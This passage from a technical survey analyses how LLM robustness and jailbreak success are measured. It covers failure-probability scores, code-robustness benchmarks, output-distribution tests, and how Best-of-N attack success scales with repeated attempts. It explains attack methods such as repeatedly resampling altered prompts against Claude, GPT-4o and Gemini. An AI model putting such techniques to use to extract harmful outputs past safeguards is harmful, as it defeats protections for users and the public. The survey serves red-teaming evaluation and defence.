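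Narrowing the distribution to right turns in the rain made that result visible. An average over all driving scenes could look good even if one type of scene almost always went wrong. Model B has the same problem. If its bad 1 percent were the phrasing of people writing in a second language, those people would get a failure every time, and the joint probability would still be 0.01. A tester who suspects that a particular group is affected can calculate a separate average for it, but this doesn't help with a group nobody has thought of.

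### A limit on the share of dangerous prompts

Another approach is to decide first how much failure is tolerable on a single prompt and then how many prompts may exceed that level. This gives the nested form:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big[p(x)>\tau\big]\le\rho$$

The threshold τ applies to p(x) for a single prompt, and ρ is the largest acceptable share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds τ. When each prompt always produces the same output, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so the share is the same for every τ below 1. This share equals the joint probability, so the joint and nested forms differ only when outputs vary. If prompts are weighted equally, the share also equals 1 − PR.

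With τ = 0.05, none of model A's rewordings and 1 percent of model B's are above the threshold, so model A passes at ρ = 0.005 and model B fails. With τ = 0.005, all of model A's rewordings are above the threshold and model B's share is still 1 percent, so model B passes at ρ = 0.02 and model A fails.

So the ranking depends on τ, and a tester needs a reason for choosing its value. One sensible basis is how often people will send the prompt. If a million people type the same words, a failure probability of 0.005 means about 5,000 failures, which may be far too many. When there is no good reason to prefer one threshold, the tester can compare the two models by plotting the share of prompts whose failure probability is above τ, for every value of τ.

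The joint and nested scores do constrain each other. Prompts above the threshold can fail at most every time, and the others fail at most a fraction τ of the time, so a model that passes the nested test has

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[p(x)\big]\le\rho+(1-\rho)\tau$$

For τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, the limit is 5.95 percent. A model could therefore fail on about one attempt in seventeen and still meet a standard under which "99 percent of prompts are safe". Conversely, the share of prompts with p(x) above τ can't exceed the joint probability divided by τ. A joint probability of 0.01 guarantees only that no more than 20 percent of prompts fail more than 5 percent of the time.

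*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) applies the nested form to open-weight models. It defines τ the other way round, as the lowest acceptable probability of a good response, and calls a prompt risky when its failure probability exceeds 1 − τ. For each prompt, a program explores the possible outputs to calculate lower and upper limits on the failure probability, and the prompt stays "open" if the threshold lies between them. The researchers then draw prompts from a distribution and calculate a confidence interval for the share that is risky.

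For a distribution of adversarial prompts, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent were risky. This held for all five models tested and all three tasks, which concerned leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. The figure depends on the threshold τ, so it is meaningful only when τ is given.

Without access to the model's probabilities, a tester has to estimate p(x) for every prompt by sampling, and sampling noise can reverse the result. Suppose the tester samples 20 outputs for each rewording and flags it as risky if more than 5 percent of them fail, meaning two or more. For model A, the tester will flag about 1.7 percent of rewordings by chance, although none has a p(x) above 0.05. For model B, the tester will flag exactly the bad 1 percent, so model A will wrongly appear to have more risky prompts. With 100 outputs per rewording, the false flags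 fall to about 0.05 percent, but the test needs five times as many outputs.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) reports robustness at both levels, giving the share of individual examples that its method can certify and a guarantee for the population they come from. It also finds that random rewordings with the same meaning systematically shift the average outputs of a model's internal parts. Correcting for this shift, without retraining the model, improved both the certified share and the population guarantee and recovered much of the lost performance.

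Work on agents uses a similar nested definition for a different kind of change. An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, such as shopping on a website. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, leave the prompt alone and perturb the model itself, for example by adding noise to its internal values, deleting some of its connections or storing its numbers less precisely. Let G(ξ) be the agent's average reward over many runs after the change ξ, and let Ḡ be the average of G over all the changes that the tester might draw. The agent is (δ, ε, β)-robust if, for random changes of size at most δ,

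$$\mathbb{P}_{\xi}\big[G(\xi)\ge\bar G-\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\beta$$

An agent is robust under this definition if the probability that its reward falls more than ε below Ḡ, its average reward after the changes, is at most β. Such changes can have large effects, and removing 20 percent of the channels in one type of layer almost eliminated performance on the shopping task. Because Ḡ is measured after the changes, an agent whose reward dropped to zero under every one of them would count as perfectly robust. The result is therefore not very informative unless the original reward is reported with it.

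### Requiring every rewording to work

A tester can judge computer code by running it and seeing whether it passes its tests. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses such tests to measure whether models still write correct code after small changes to their instructions, such as typos, paraphrases, new function names and different layouts. For each programming problem x and each kind of change, it creates s random variants x₁, …, x_s. The model then writes n programs for each variant.

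The scoring goes through these programs in rounds. Round i succeeds only if the i-th program for every one of the s variants is correct. If w(x) is the number of successful rounds, the score is

$$\text{Robust Pass}_s@k=1-\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-w(x)-j}{n-j}\Big]$$

The product is the chance that all k rounds picked at random from the n failed. The score is therefore the chance that at least one of the k rounds succeeded on every variant. With only one variant and its wording unchanged, the score is the usual Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs works.

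The score covers only the variants that the tester drew, although Wang and colleagues call it a worst-case measure. If a model has a 1 percent chance of failing each variant of a problem, it will pass all of five variants about 95 percent of the time and all of a hundred about 37 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues saw this effect in one model, whose measured loss of performance kept growing as they raised the number of variants, s, from 1 to 10. They chose s = 5 as a compromise between the amount of testing and its severity.

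The imaginary models show what k does. The table gives their expected Robust Pass scores when a correct answer counts as the success.

| Variants (s) | Either model, k = 1 | Model A, k = 5 | Model B, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | over 99.99% | 99.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% | over 99.99% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% | over 99.99% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.0% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 89.8% | 36.6% |

At k = 1 the two are identical. With more rounds, model A improves because its failures are accidents that probably won't recur in the next round. Model B doesn't improve, since a variant that fails once fails in every round.

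A larger k makes the test more lenient. This suits programming, where a developer can run five programs and keep the one that works, but not harmful outputs, where one bad answer in five is a failure. A safety version of the score would have to use the chance that all s × k outputs are acceptable. With five variants and five outputs each, that chance is 0.99²⁵, or about 78 percent, for model A and 95 percent for model B, which reverses the ranking in the table.

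In their main tests, Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding with n = k = 1, which removes most of the variation in outputs. They also combined all the changes of one type, so to pass on docstrings (plain-language descriptions of what a program should do), a model had to succeed on all 50 prompts, with five versions of each of ten kinds of change. The largest model they tested, CodeGen-16B, solved 30.5 percent of the original problems on a standard benchmark but 12.8 percent under this rule.

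This decline can look severe even if the model rarely fails, because the model has to pass 50 prompts in a row. If failures were independent, a failure rate of 1.7 percent per prompt would produce the whole decline. Failures probably cluster on certain problems and certain kinds of change, though, so the typical rate could be higher. We can't tell from the score alone whether a model is slightly unreliable everywhere or regularly fails on a particular kind of typo.

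Wang and colleagues express the loss as a share of the original performance, and call it Robust Drop:

$$\text{Robust Drop}_s@k=\frac{\text{Pass}@k-\text{Robust Pass}_s@k}{\text{Pass}@k}$$

The relative drop for CodeGen-16B is 58 percent. The smaller CodeGen-2B fell from 23.2 to 12.2 percent, a relative drop of 47 percent. The larger model scored higher both times but dropped by a greater proportion because it started from a higher score. Someone choosing between them would presumably prefer the larger model, so the relative drop is misleading without the scores before and after the changes.

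Another measure, Robust Relative, counts problems where the result changed in either direction. For CodeGen-16B it was 35 percent on the docstring changes, and the model had originally failed up to half of those problems but then solved them on at least one variant. Wang and colleagues concede that it is arguable whether changes from wrong to right count as a lack of robustness. They show that the output depends on irrelevant details, but they also help a user whose typo leads to a correct program.

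Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, extended the method to Java, C++ and JavaScript and used over 700 tests per problem instead of about seven. When all five variants had to succeed, the largest Robust Drop was 90 percent, for a small model writing Java from altered docstrings. They also report a relaxed score that requires success on only three of the five. If a model failed each variant independently 20 percent of the time, it would pass all five 33 percent of the time but at least three 94 percent of the time. Under the relaxed score, some Java results were slightly better after the changes than before.

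Results from the five variants are harder to interpret for two reasons. When the text to be changed is very short, such as a one-word function name, several variants can be identical, so the model receives fewer than five different prompts. Rabbi and colleagues also describe their scoring as greedy but list a sampling temperature of 0.2, so some failures may come from the random choice of tokens rather than the wording.

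### Comparing whole output distributions

All the scores so far depend on a judge to decide which outputs are failures, which may be difficult for an essay or a piece of advice. One alternative is to measure how much the outputs change when the prompt changes. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat this as a statistical test. They point out that comparing one answer to each prompt would be useless, because two answers to the same prompt can also differ.

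Their procedure begins with m outputs for the original prompt and m for the altered one. A separate program turns each output into a vector that represents its meaning, so the similarity of any two outputs can be measured as a number. The set P₀ contains the similarities between pairs of outputs for the original prompt, and P₁ contains the similarities between outputs for the original prompt and outputs for the altered one. If the alteration has no effect, the two sets should look much the same.

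The effect size ω measures how different they are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum when they don't overlap at all:

$$\omega=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0\,\|\,Q)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,Q),\qquad Q=\tfrac12(P_0+P_1)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

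To find out whether ω is larger than chance would produce, the program shuffles all 2m outputs, splits them at random into two new groups of m and calculates ω again. It does this B times. If c of the shuffled values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+c}{1+B}$$

A small p-value means that random shuffling rarely produces a difference as large as the one observed. The p-value is unrelated to the failure probability p(x). The shuffling reuses outputs the tester already has, so it needs no further calls to the model.

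Rauba and colleagues tried this on a medical question, telling the model to answer in eight different roles, including doctor, nurse, comedian and child. They expected the four medical roles to make no difference and the four non-medical roles to change the answers. No medical role significantly changed the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Two of the non-medical roles significantly changed GPT-4's answers, and three changed GPT-3.5's.

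They conclude that smaller models are less robust. Gemma-2-9B supports this, since its responses changed for three medical roles and no others. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the conclusion, because its responses changed for three non-medical roles and no medical ones, which is as close to the expected pattern as GPT-3.5 came and closer than GPT-4. Across the experiment's 72 comparisons, about four would appear significant at the 5 percent level even if no role had any effect. Rauba and colleagues recommend a stricter level when testing many changes at once.

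The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. Values around 0.2 were common where there was no significant change, so an ω of 0.22 doesn't mean that 22 percent of the answers were different. A non-significant result means only that the test found no difference with that measure of similarity and that number of outputs, so the two distributions may still differ.

The more basic problem is that this distance measures how much the outputs change, not how harmful they are. Model A has the same output distribution for every rewording, so its distance is zero and it looks perfectly robust, although it fails 1 percent of the time. A model that gave a dangerous answer to every prompt would also look perfectly robust. But a model that gives the same correct advice in a more childlike style may show a large and significant shift.

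The test can also miss a rare harm. If an altered prompt raises the failure probability from 0 to 1 percent, a sample of 20 outputs will contain no failures 82 percent of the time, and no statistical method can detect the difference from such a sample.

Deciding in advance which changes should matter helps with the first of these problems. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease and altered the patient's details. The advice should change when a new cholesterol level puts the patient in a different risk group, but not when the patient is given a new name. Which model was best depended on how many false alarms were allowed. Phi-3 detected the most relevant changes when at most 1 percent of irrelevant ones could trigger a shift, and Mistral-7B did when the limit was 5 percent. A person has to decide which changes are relevant, so the method still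 depends on some human judgment.

Maloyan compares distributions one token at a time. His metric R_stab takes a reference answer to the original prompt, usually the greedy one, and steps through its T tokens. At each step t it compares the model's probabilities for the next token given the original prompt x with those given a rewording x′. In both cases the model sees the same reference answer up to that point. With a Jensen–Shannon divergence scaled to run from 0 to 1,

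$$D_T(x,x')=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(q_t(\cdot\mid x),\,q_t(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

$$R_{\mathrm{stab}}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_{x'\in N(x)}D_T(x,x')\Big]$$

Using the same answer in both calculations separates the direct effect of the wording from the drift between two answers once they differ. But it can also make a serious safety failure look small. Suppose the reference answer is a refusal of 200 tokens that begins with "Sorry", and the reworded prompt makes the model certain to begin with "Sure" instead. The divergence at the first token is 1. After that, the calculation supplies "Sorry" in both cases, and the model may well continue the refusal in the same way. The average divergence would then be 1/200, or 0.005, even though the rewording turned a refusal into compliance.

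Because of such cases, R_stab gives no limit on how often attacks succeed, and Maloyan leaves the search for one as an open problem. He does prove a limit for a simpler metric that looks only at decisions. Let h(x) be the model's final decision on prompt x under a fixed decoding rule, for example "refuse" or "comply". Then

$$R_{\mathrm{class}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_{x'\in N(x)}\mathbf 1\{h(x)\ne h(x')\}\Big]$$

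The indicator **1** equals 1 when the two decisions differ and 0 when they agree. R_class is therefore the share of prompts on which no rewording in the neighbourhood changes the decision. The vulnerability V is the probability that an attack, drawn at random from a given family and applied to a random prompt, leads to an undesirable output. The result is

$$V(h)\le 1-R_{\mathrm{class}}(h)$$

If 80 percent of prompts keep their decision under every change in N(x), these attacks succeed at most 20 percent of the time.

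The proof starts with a successful attack on a prompt x. The attack must have changed the model's decision, because the decision on x was acceptable. The altered prompt is in N(x), so x is unstable under the definition of R_class. Successful attacks can therefore occur only on unstable prompts, whose share is 1 − R_class.

Each step depends on one of three conditions: the decision is deterministic, the model never produces an undesirable output on an unaltered prompt, and every attack stays inside N(x). If the model produces undesirable outputs on a share c of the unaltered prompts, the limit rises to c + 1 − R_class.

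Models A and B show that the bound may be a poor guide to failures under sampled outputs and random rewordings. Suppose model B behaves as described on every request. Each request then has some rewording that changes the decision, so R_class is 0 and the bound allows V to be anything up to 1, although a random rewording fails only 1 percent of the time. Model A has no fixed decision until a decoding rule is chosen. If its greedy answer is safe for every rewording, R_class is 1 and V is 0, but users who receive sampled outputs still get a failure once in a hundred attempts. Maloyan gives a separate definition of V for sampled outputs and notes that the two need not agree.

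Requiring attacks to stay inside N(x) excludes most jailbreaks, which are usually much longer than the original prompt and worded quite differently. For these jailbreaks, Maloyan offers only a curve fitted to observed attacks, and the curve's parameters can vary between families of models and attacks.

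## Why does attack success rise with the number of attempts?

An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, and can use a short program to do so thousands of times. The success of repeated attempts is usually measured by the attack success rate at k attempts (ASR@k), which is the expected share of requests for which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

For a single request, it follows from elementary probability. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability θ and no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − θ, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − θ)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − θ)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

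$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = 1-(1-\theta)^k$$

With θ = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 100 attempts, 95 percent after 300 and 99.996 percent after 1,000. The chance of no success falls exponentially, halving every 69 attempts.

### A slower rise across many requests

Real tests average over many requests, and the average rises much more slowly. The best-known measurements come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from the public collection HarmBench. Each attempt used a newly altered prompt and a sampling temperature of 1. People reviewed the outputs that a classifier had flagged as harmful.

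A single attempt with the plain request succeeded for 0.6 percent of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. After 10,000 attempts with altered versions of the request, the success rate was 78 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reached 89 percent on GPT-4o and 52 percent on a version of Llama 3 8B with an extra defence called circuit breaking. Much of the rise came in the first 100 attempts, after which the rate was 41 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent on GPT-4o.

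Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described most of these curves well:

$$-\log \mathrm{ASR}@k \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When ASR@k is close to 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. The exponent b determines how fast the left side falls as k grows. A later fit to the same data gives b = 0.395 for GPT-4o and b = 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so ten times as many attempts divide the left side by about 2.5 for GPT-4o and 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. For a single request with θ = 0.01, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts divides the left side by more than 10,000.

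Power laws fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that ended with high success rates. The curve for GPT-4o seemed to bend slightly below the fitted line.

### Where the power law comes from

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) set out to explain how exponential curves could average to a power law. They first checked each request in the data of Hughes and colleagues separately and found that it followed the exponential formula. The power law therefore had to come from differences between requests.

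Write f(θ) for the density of θ across requests, which describes how common each value is. The average over requests is

$$\mathrm{ASR}@k = 1-\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^k f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

and the integral is the share of requests with no success yet. After k attempts, nearly every request with θ well above 1/k has succeeded, and hardly any with θ well below 1/k has. The failures that remain at 1,000 attempts are mostly requests with θ below about one in a thousand, and those that remain at 10,000 are mostly below one in ten thousand. How fast the share falls depends on how many such requests there are.

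Now suppose that f(θ) is close to Cθ^(b−1) when θ is near zero. For small θ, (1 − θ)^k is close to e^(−kθ), so the share without a success is approximately

$$C\int_0^\infty \theta^{\,b-1}e^{-k\theta}\,d\theta$$

Substituting u = kθ brings k outside the integral:

$$C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty u^{\,b-1}e^{-u}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The gamma function Γ(b) is a constant here. Since −log(1 − s) is close to s when s is small, −log ASR@k follows the same power law.

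In the simplest case, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. Then b = 1 and the integral is exactly 1/(k + 1), so one request in 100 still has no success after 99 attempts. If every request instead had θ = 0.5, which is the same average, the share with no success after 99 attempts would be about 10⁻³⁰.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. Their first theorem says that a power law in the density near zero is enough to produce a power law in the number of attempts. If constants b, C and ε, all greater than zero, exist such that for small θ

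$$f(\theta)=C\theta^{\,b-1}+O(\theta^{\,b-1+\varepsilon})$$

then for large k

$$-\log\mathrm{ASR}@k\sim C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The O term stands for an error that becomes negligible beside the main term as θ approaches zero. The second theorem says that nothing else will do. If −log ASR@k ∼ Ak^(−b) for large k, then under mild conditions on how smooth f is,

$$f(\theta)\sim\frac{A}{\Gamma(b)}\,\theta^{\,b-1}\quad\text{as }\theta\to0$$

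The fitted exponent b was below 0.5 for all the text attacks. When b is below 1, the density of per-attempt success probabilities grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so these curves imply a large group of requests for which an attack is very hard but not impossible.

Llama 3 8B didn't follow the law. Its −log ASR@k fell faster than any power, and Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by the absence of such a group: every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests were left to slow the average. (Hughes and colleagues give a final rate of 94 percent for this model, presumably because the human reviewers overruled some of the classifier's verdicts.)

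The theorems don't explain why the density should have this shape. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a curve that follows a clean power law. If they are right, a different collection of requests could give a different exponent for the same model.

### A worked case with the Beta distribution

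A common way to describe differences in θ is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β:

$$f(\theta)=\frac{\theta^{\,\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\,\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The Beta function B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. The distribution is convenient because multiplying f(θ) by (1 − θ)^k only raises the second exponent by k. The integral for the share without a success is therefore another Beta function:

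$$1-\mathrm{ASR}@k=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)}\sim\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

So α is the exponent of the power law. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to predict success at large k from small tests, and simulates it with α = 0.4 and β = 4. The table compares this case with a set of identical requests with the same one-shot rate.

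| Attempts | Requests vary, Beta(0.4, 4) | Every request has the same θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | practically 100% |

Differences in θ between requests always lower ASR@k for a given one-shot rate. Easy requests need only a few attempts, so further attempts on them add nothing, while about 12 percent of requests in this example have a θ below one in a thousand.

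The same formula can be written as a product, which makes it easier to see what happens from one attempt to the next:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}@k=\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+j}{\alpha+\beta+j}$$

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails on a request that has already failed j times, so the chance that that attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j). In the example, this is 9.1 percent for the first attempt and 0.38 percent after 100 failures. The chance falls because 100 failures are strong evidence that the request is one of the hard ones, not because its θ has changed.

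This also explains how one attack can overtake another as the number of attempts grows. If an attack always works on a quarter of the requests and never on the others, its success rate stays at 25 percent however many attempts it gets. An attack that works 5 percent of the time on every request overtakes it at the sixth attempt. Feng and colleagues observed such a reversal against GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack with the lower one-shot success rate was ahead by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and the other on 75 percent.

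A larger α means a faster rise at large k, although one passage in Feng and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the opposite relationship. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if the requests change.

### Does the curve eventually speed up?

The power law requires some requests to have a θ arbitrarily close to zero. If even the hardest request has a θ above some minimum, the average failure rate should eventually fall exponentially, as it does for a single request.

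Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, state this as a theorem that covers both cases. Let e^(−μ) be the highest probability of a safe output that any request approaches, so that the smallest θ is 1 − e^(−μ). Their assumption concerns how many requests lie near this safest end. As ε approaches zero,

$$\mathbb{P}\big[1-\theta\ge e^{-\mu}(1-\varepsilon)\big]\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$$

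with constants c and ν. A small ν means that many requests are almost as safe as the safest. The result, for large k, is

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}@k\sim c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

If μ = 0, the exponential factor is always 1 and the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues remains, with ν as its exponent. If μ is greater than zero, the exponential factor starts to dominate when k is around 1/μ. For μ = 0.001, the factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000, so a test that stopped at 100 attempts would hardly show its effect.

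Halder and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models on collections of harmful requests, with and without adversarial text in the prompt, and used Mistral-7B as the judge. They plotted log(−log ASR@k) against log k, where a power law is a straight line and an exponential bends downwards. Without the adversarial text, the curves followed the power law. With it, fitting them generally required the exponential term as well. Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent clearly, but the curve for a stronger model that they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed nearly straight.

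To explain the change, they borrow a model from the physics of disordered magnets. An output is a string of N values, each +1 or −1, written σ. Its probability given the prompt x is

$$\mathbb{P}(\sigma\mid x)\propto e^{-\beta H_x(\sigma)}$$

Here H is an energy that depends on the prompt through random weights, and β (unrelated to the Beta parameter) controls how strongly the model favours low energies. When β is large, the likely outputs fall into separate clusters, and Halder and colleagues label some of them unsafe. The adversarial text acts as a bias towards the unsafe clusters. A weak bias leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, which gives μ = 0. A strong bias puts some unsafe probability into every prompt, which gives μ > 0. A simple system can therefore behave in both ways, but this is weak evidence about why real models do, because they choose among many thousands of tokens in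 sequence.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, thinks that the exponential part may come from the test rather than from the model, because a benchmark has a finite number of requests and one of them is the hardest. For example, if four requests have θ equal to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the expected share without a success is 57 percent after 100 attempts, 32 percent after 1,000 and 9 percent after 10,000. This decline is slow because the requests vary widely in difficulty. By 100,000 attempts the share is 0.001 percent, nearly all of it from the hardest request, whose probability of having no success falls exponentially with the number of attempts.

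He tested this with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 altered prompts for each. The curve for Qwen2.5-3B diverged from the prediction for an unlimited population around the point where the hardest request succeeded. When he repeated the calculation with random subsets of the requests, the curve diverged later for larger subsets. This is consistent with the divergence being caused by the size of the benchmark, since a minimum θ belonging to the model wouldn't change with the number of requests.

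This seems the better explanation for Biroli's own data. The cause of Halder and colleagues' results is still open, because Biroli didn't use the kinds of adversarial text that they did. The same explanation may also apply to Llama 3 8B, since any finite set of requests gives an exponential once all of them have succeeded.

Biroli also disputes the power law. In his model, log θ follows a bell curve across requests, so very small values of θ become rare faster than under any power law. The exponent then grows slowly, roughly in proportion to log k. For Qwen2.5-3B, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of levelling off. When fitted to the first 100 prompts per request, his model predicted the share of requests without a success at up to 10,000 prompts more accurately than the Beta law did. The error in the base-10 logarithm of that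 share was 0.09 on each of two Qwen models, against 0.22 and 0.29 for the Beta law.

All five of his models are small, and his main judge's verdicts are doubtful. When people checked a sample of the outputs it had flagged for Qwen2.5-3B, they found only 14 percent harmful. A judge that sometimes flags harmless outputs can itself create a minimum θ, since even a request the model always refuses will eventually count as a success. With a stricter judge, the exponent still drifted, but the exponential part did not appear within 10,000 attempts.

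### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − θ)^k assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This holds if the attacker redraws both the prompt and the output each time. If the attacker keeps the prompt and redraws only the output, every attempt's chance of success depends on that same prompt.

Biroli gives a formula for the general case. For one request, let the attacker draw N prompts at random and sample M outputs from each. The chance of at least one success is

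$$1-\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p(x))^M\big]\Big)^N$$

With M = 1, the expectation is 1 − θ and the formula reduces to the usual one. With N = 1, it has the same form as the average over requests, with prompts in place of requests. Differences between prompts slow the rise in the same way, so for the same total number of outputs, an attack succeeds at least as often on average with new prompts as with repeated ones. This is why models A and B differed when somebody sent a single rewording 100 times.

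Hughes and colleagues found evidence that prompts differ widely in how likely they are to succeed. They took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. The average success rate ranged from 15 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many of the requests had needed hundreds of attempts, so these prompts, though unreliable, were much more likely to succeed than a typical one.

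As a rough example, suppose θ = 0.01 for a request, and a prompt that has succeeded once has a 30 percent chance of succeeding on its next output. If p(x) follows a Beta distribution across prompts, the chance of at least one success is about 9 percent for 100 outputs from one random prompt, compared with 63 percent for one output from each of 100 random prompts.

Attacks can also succeed when only the outputs are resampled and the prompt stays the same. With 500 attempts per request, altered prompts succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the plain request on the three models that Hughes and colleagues highlight, but the plain request sometimes succeeded too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests had a success rate of 100 percent when the judge checked only for refusal phrases, 50 percent when a language model scored the answers, and 42 percent in an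 informal manual review. The paper leaves open whether the later successes reveal harmful behaviour that the model usually suppresses or some are incoherent outputs that happen to satisfy the judge.

Attack success also rises with repeated attempts when only the prompts vary. At temperature zero, the success rate of Hughes and colleagues' altered prompts fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model. But if neither the prompt nor the output varies, every attempt is identical and ASR@k equals ASR@1 for every k. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a published ASR@k is meaningful only if the attempts actually differ, and that the standard formula for calculating it from stored outputs gives a number whether or not they do.

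Attempts can also depend on each other, as when an attacker uses each refusal to write the next prompt. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such attacks from its analysis because their chance of success per attempt, θ, isn't constant. It may rise with each attempt, so a curve measured with random prompts could underestimate the risk.

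Even the data behind the power law aren't fully independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that Hughes and colleagues sent attempts in batches of 60 and stopped working on a request once it had succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the effect minor, but suspect it explains why two ways of estimating the exponent agreed less well for these attacks than for mathematics problems, each of which had 10,000 independent attempts.

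### Beyond the last attempt

A curve that fits well at small k can also be too pessimistic about the model's defences or too optimistic. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the share without a success may be a sum of two power laws, one of which is invisible at first. Suppose it is

$$\frac{0.9}{k}+\frac{0.05}{k^{0.2}}$$

The first term dominates at the start, so a line drawn through the values at 1 and 10 attempts underestimates how many requests remain at 10,000. It predicts about 0.03 percent, but the true figure is 0.8 percent, about thirty times as many.

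Some requests may never succeed. If a share π of them has θ exactly zero, ASR@k can't rise above 1 − π, and −log ASR@k levels off above zero. The theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues don't cover this case because they assume that θ has a density, with no positive probability at exactly zero. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack may eventually succeed on any request, which would be false if even one request had θ = 0, but they add that this suggestion needs confirmation at much larger k.

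Top-k sampling or a filter that always blocks the output can make θ exactly zero. Without such a limit, θ is positive because softmax gives every token some probability, but it could be so small, say 10⁻⁵⁰, that no attacker could make enough attempts to expect a success.

Measurements can't separate these possibilities. A request with θ = 0.0001 has a 37 percent chance of failing on all 10,000 attempts, so the half of the requests that never succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro could include some that are impossible and some that needed a few thousand more attempts. The early part of the curve is little help. If 5 percent of requests were impossible and the rest followed Beta(0.4, 4), ASR@100 would be 70 percent instead of 74 percent, and that difference is only about one standard error in a test with 159 requests.

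## Which success rate should be reported when an attacker can try many times?

Different ways of scoring the same set of attempts can produce very different success rates and can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The previous section compared a narrow attack, which always works on a quarter of the requests and never on the rest, with a broad one, which works 5 percent of the time on each request. In the table, E is the average over requests, F is the fixed cost of preparing an attack, and u is the cost of one attempt.

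| Score | Formula | Question it answers | Narrow attack | Broad attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | E[θ] | How often does a single attempt work? | 25% | 5% |
| ASR@k, with k = 100 | E[1 − (1 − θ)^k] | What share of requests can a persistent attacker get answered? | 25% | 99.4% |
| Success on all k attempts, with k = 10 | E[θ^k] | How often does the attack work every time? | 25% | practically 0 |
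| Whole curve | ASR@k for every k | How much does each extra attempt add? | flat at 25% | rises from 5% towards 100% |
| Median attempts to first success | smallest k with ASR@k ≥ 50% | How long does a typical request hold out? | never succeeds | 14 |
| Cost to reach a set rate, here 50% | F + u·k for one request | How much would the attacker have to spend? | no sum is enough | F + 14u |

The one-shot rate is appropriate when an attacker gets only one chance at each target. Multiplying it by the number of attempts also gives the expected number of successes, so 1,000 attempts with the broad attack should succeed about 50 times. ASR@k is appropriate when an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success.

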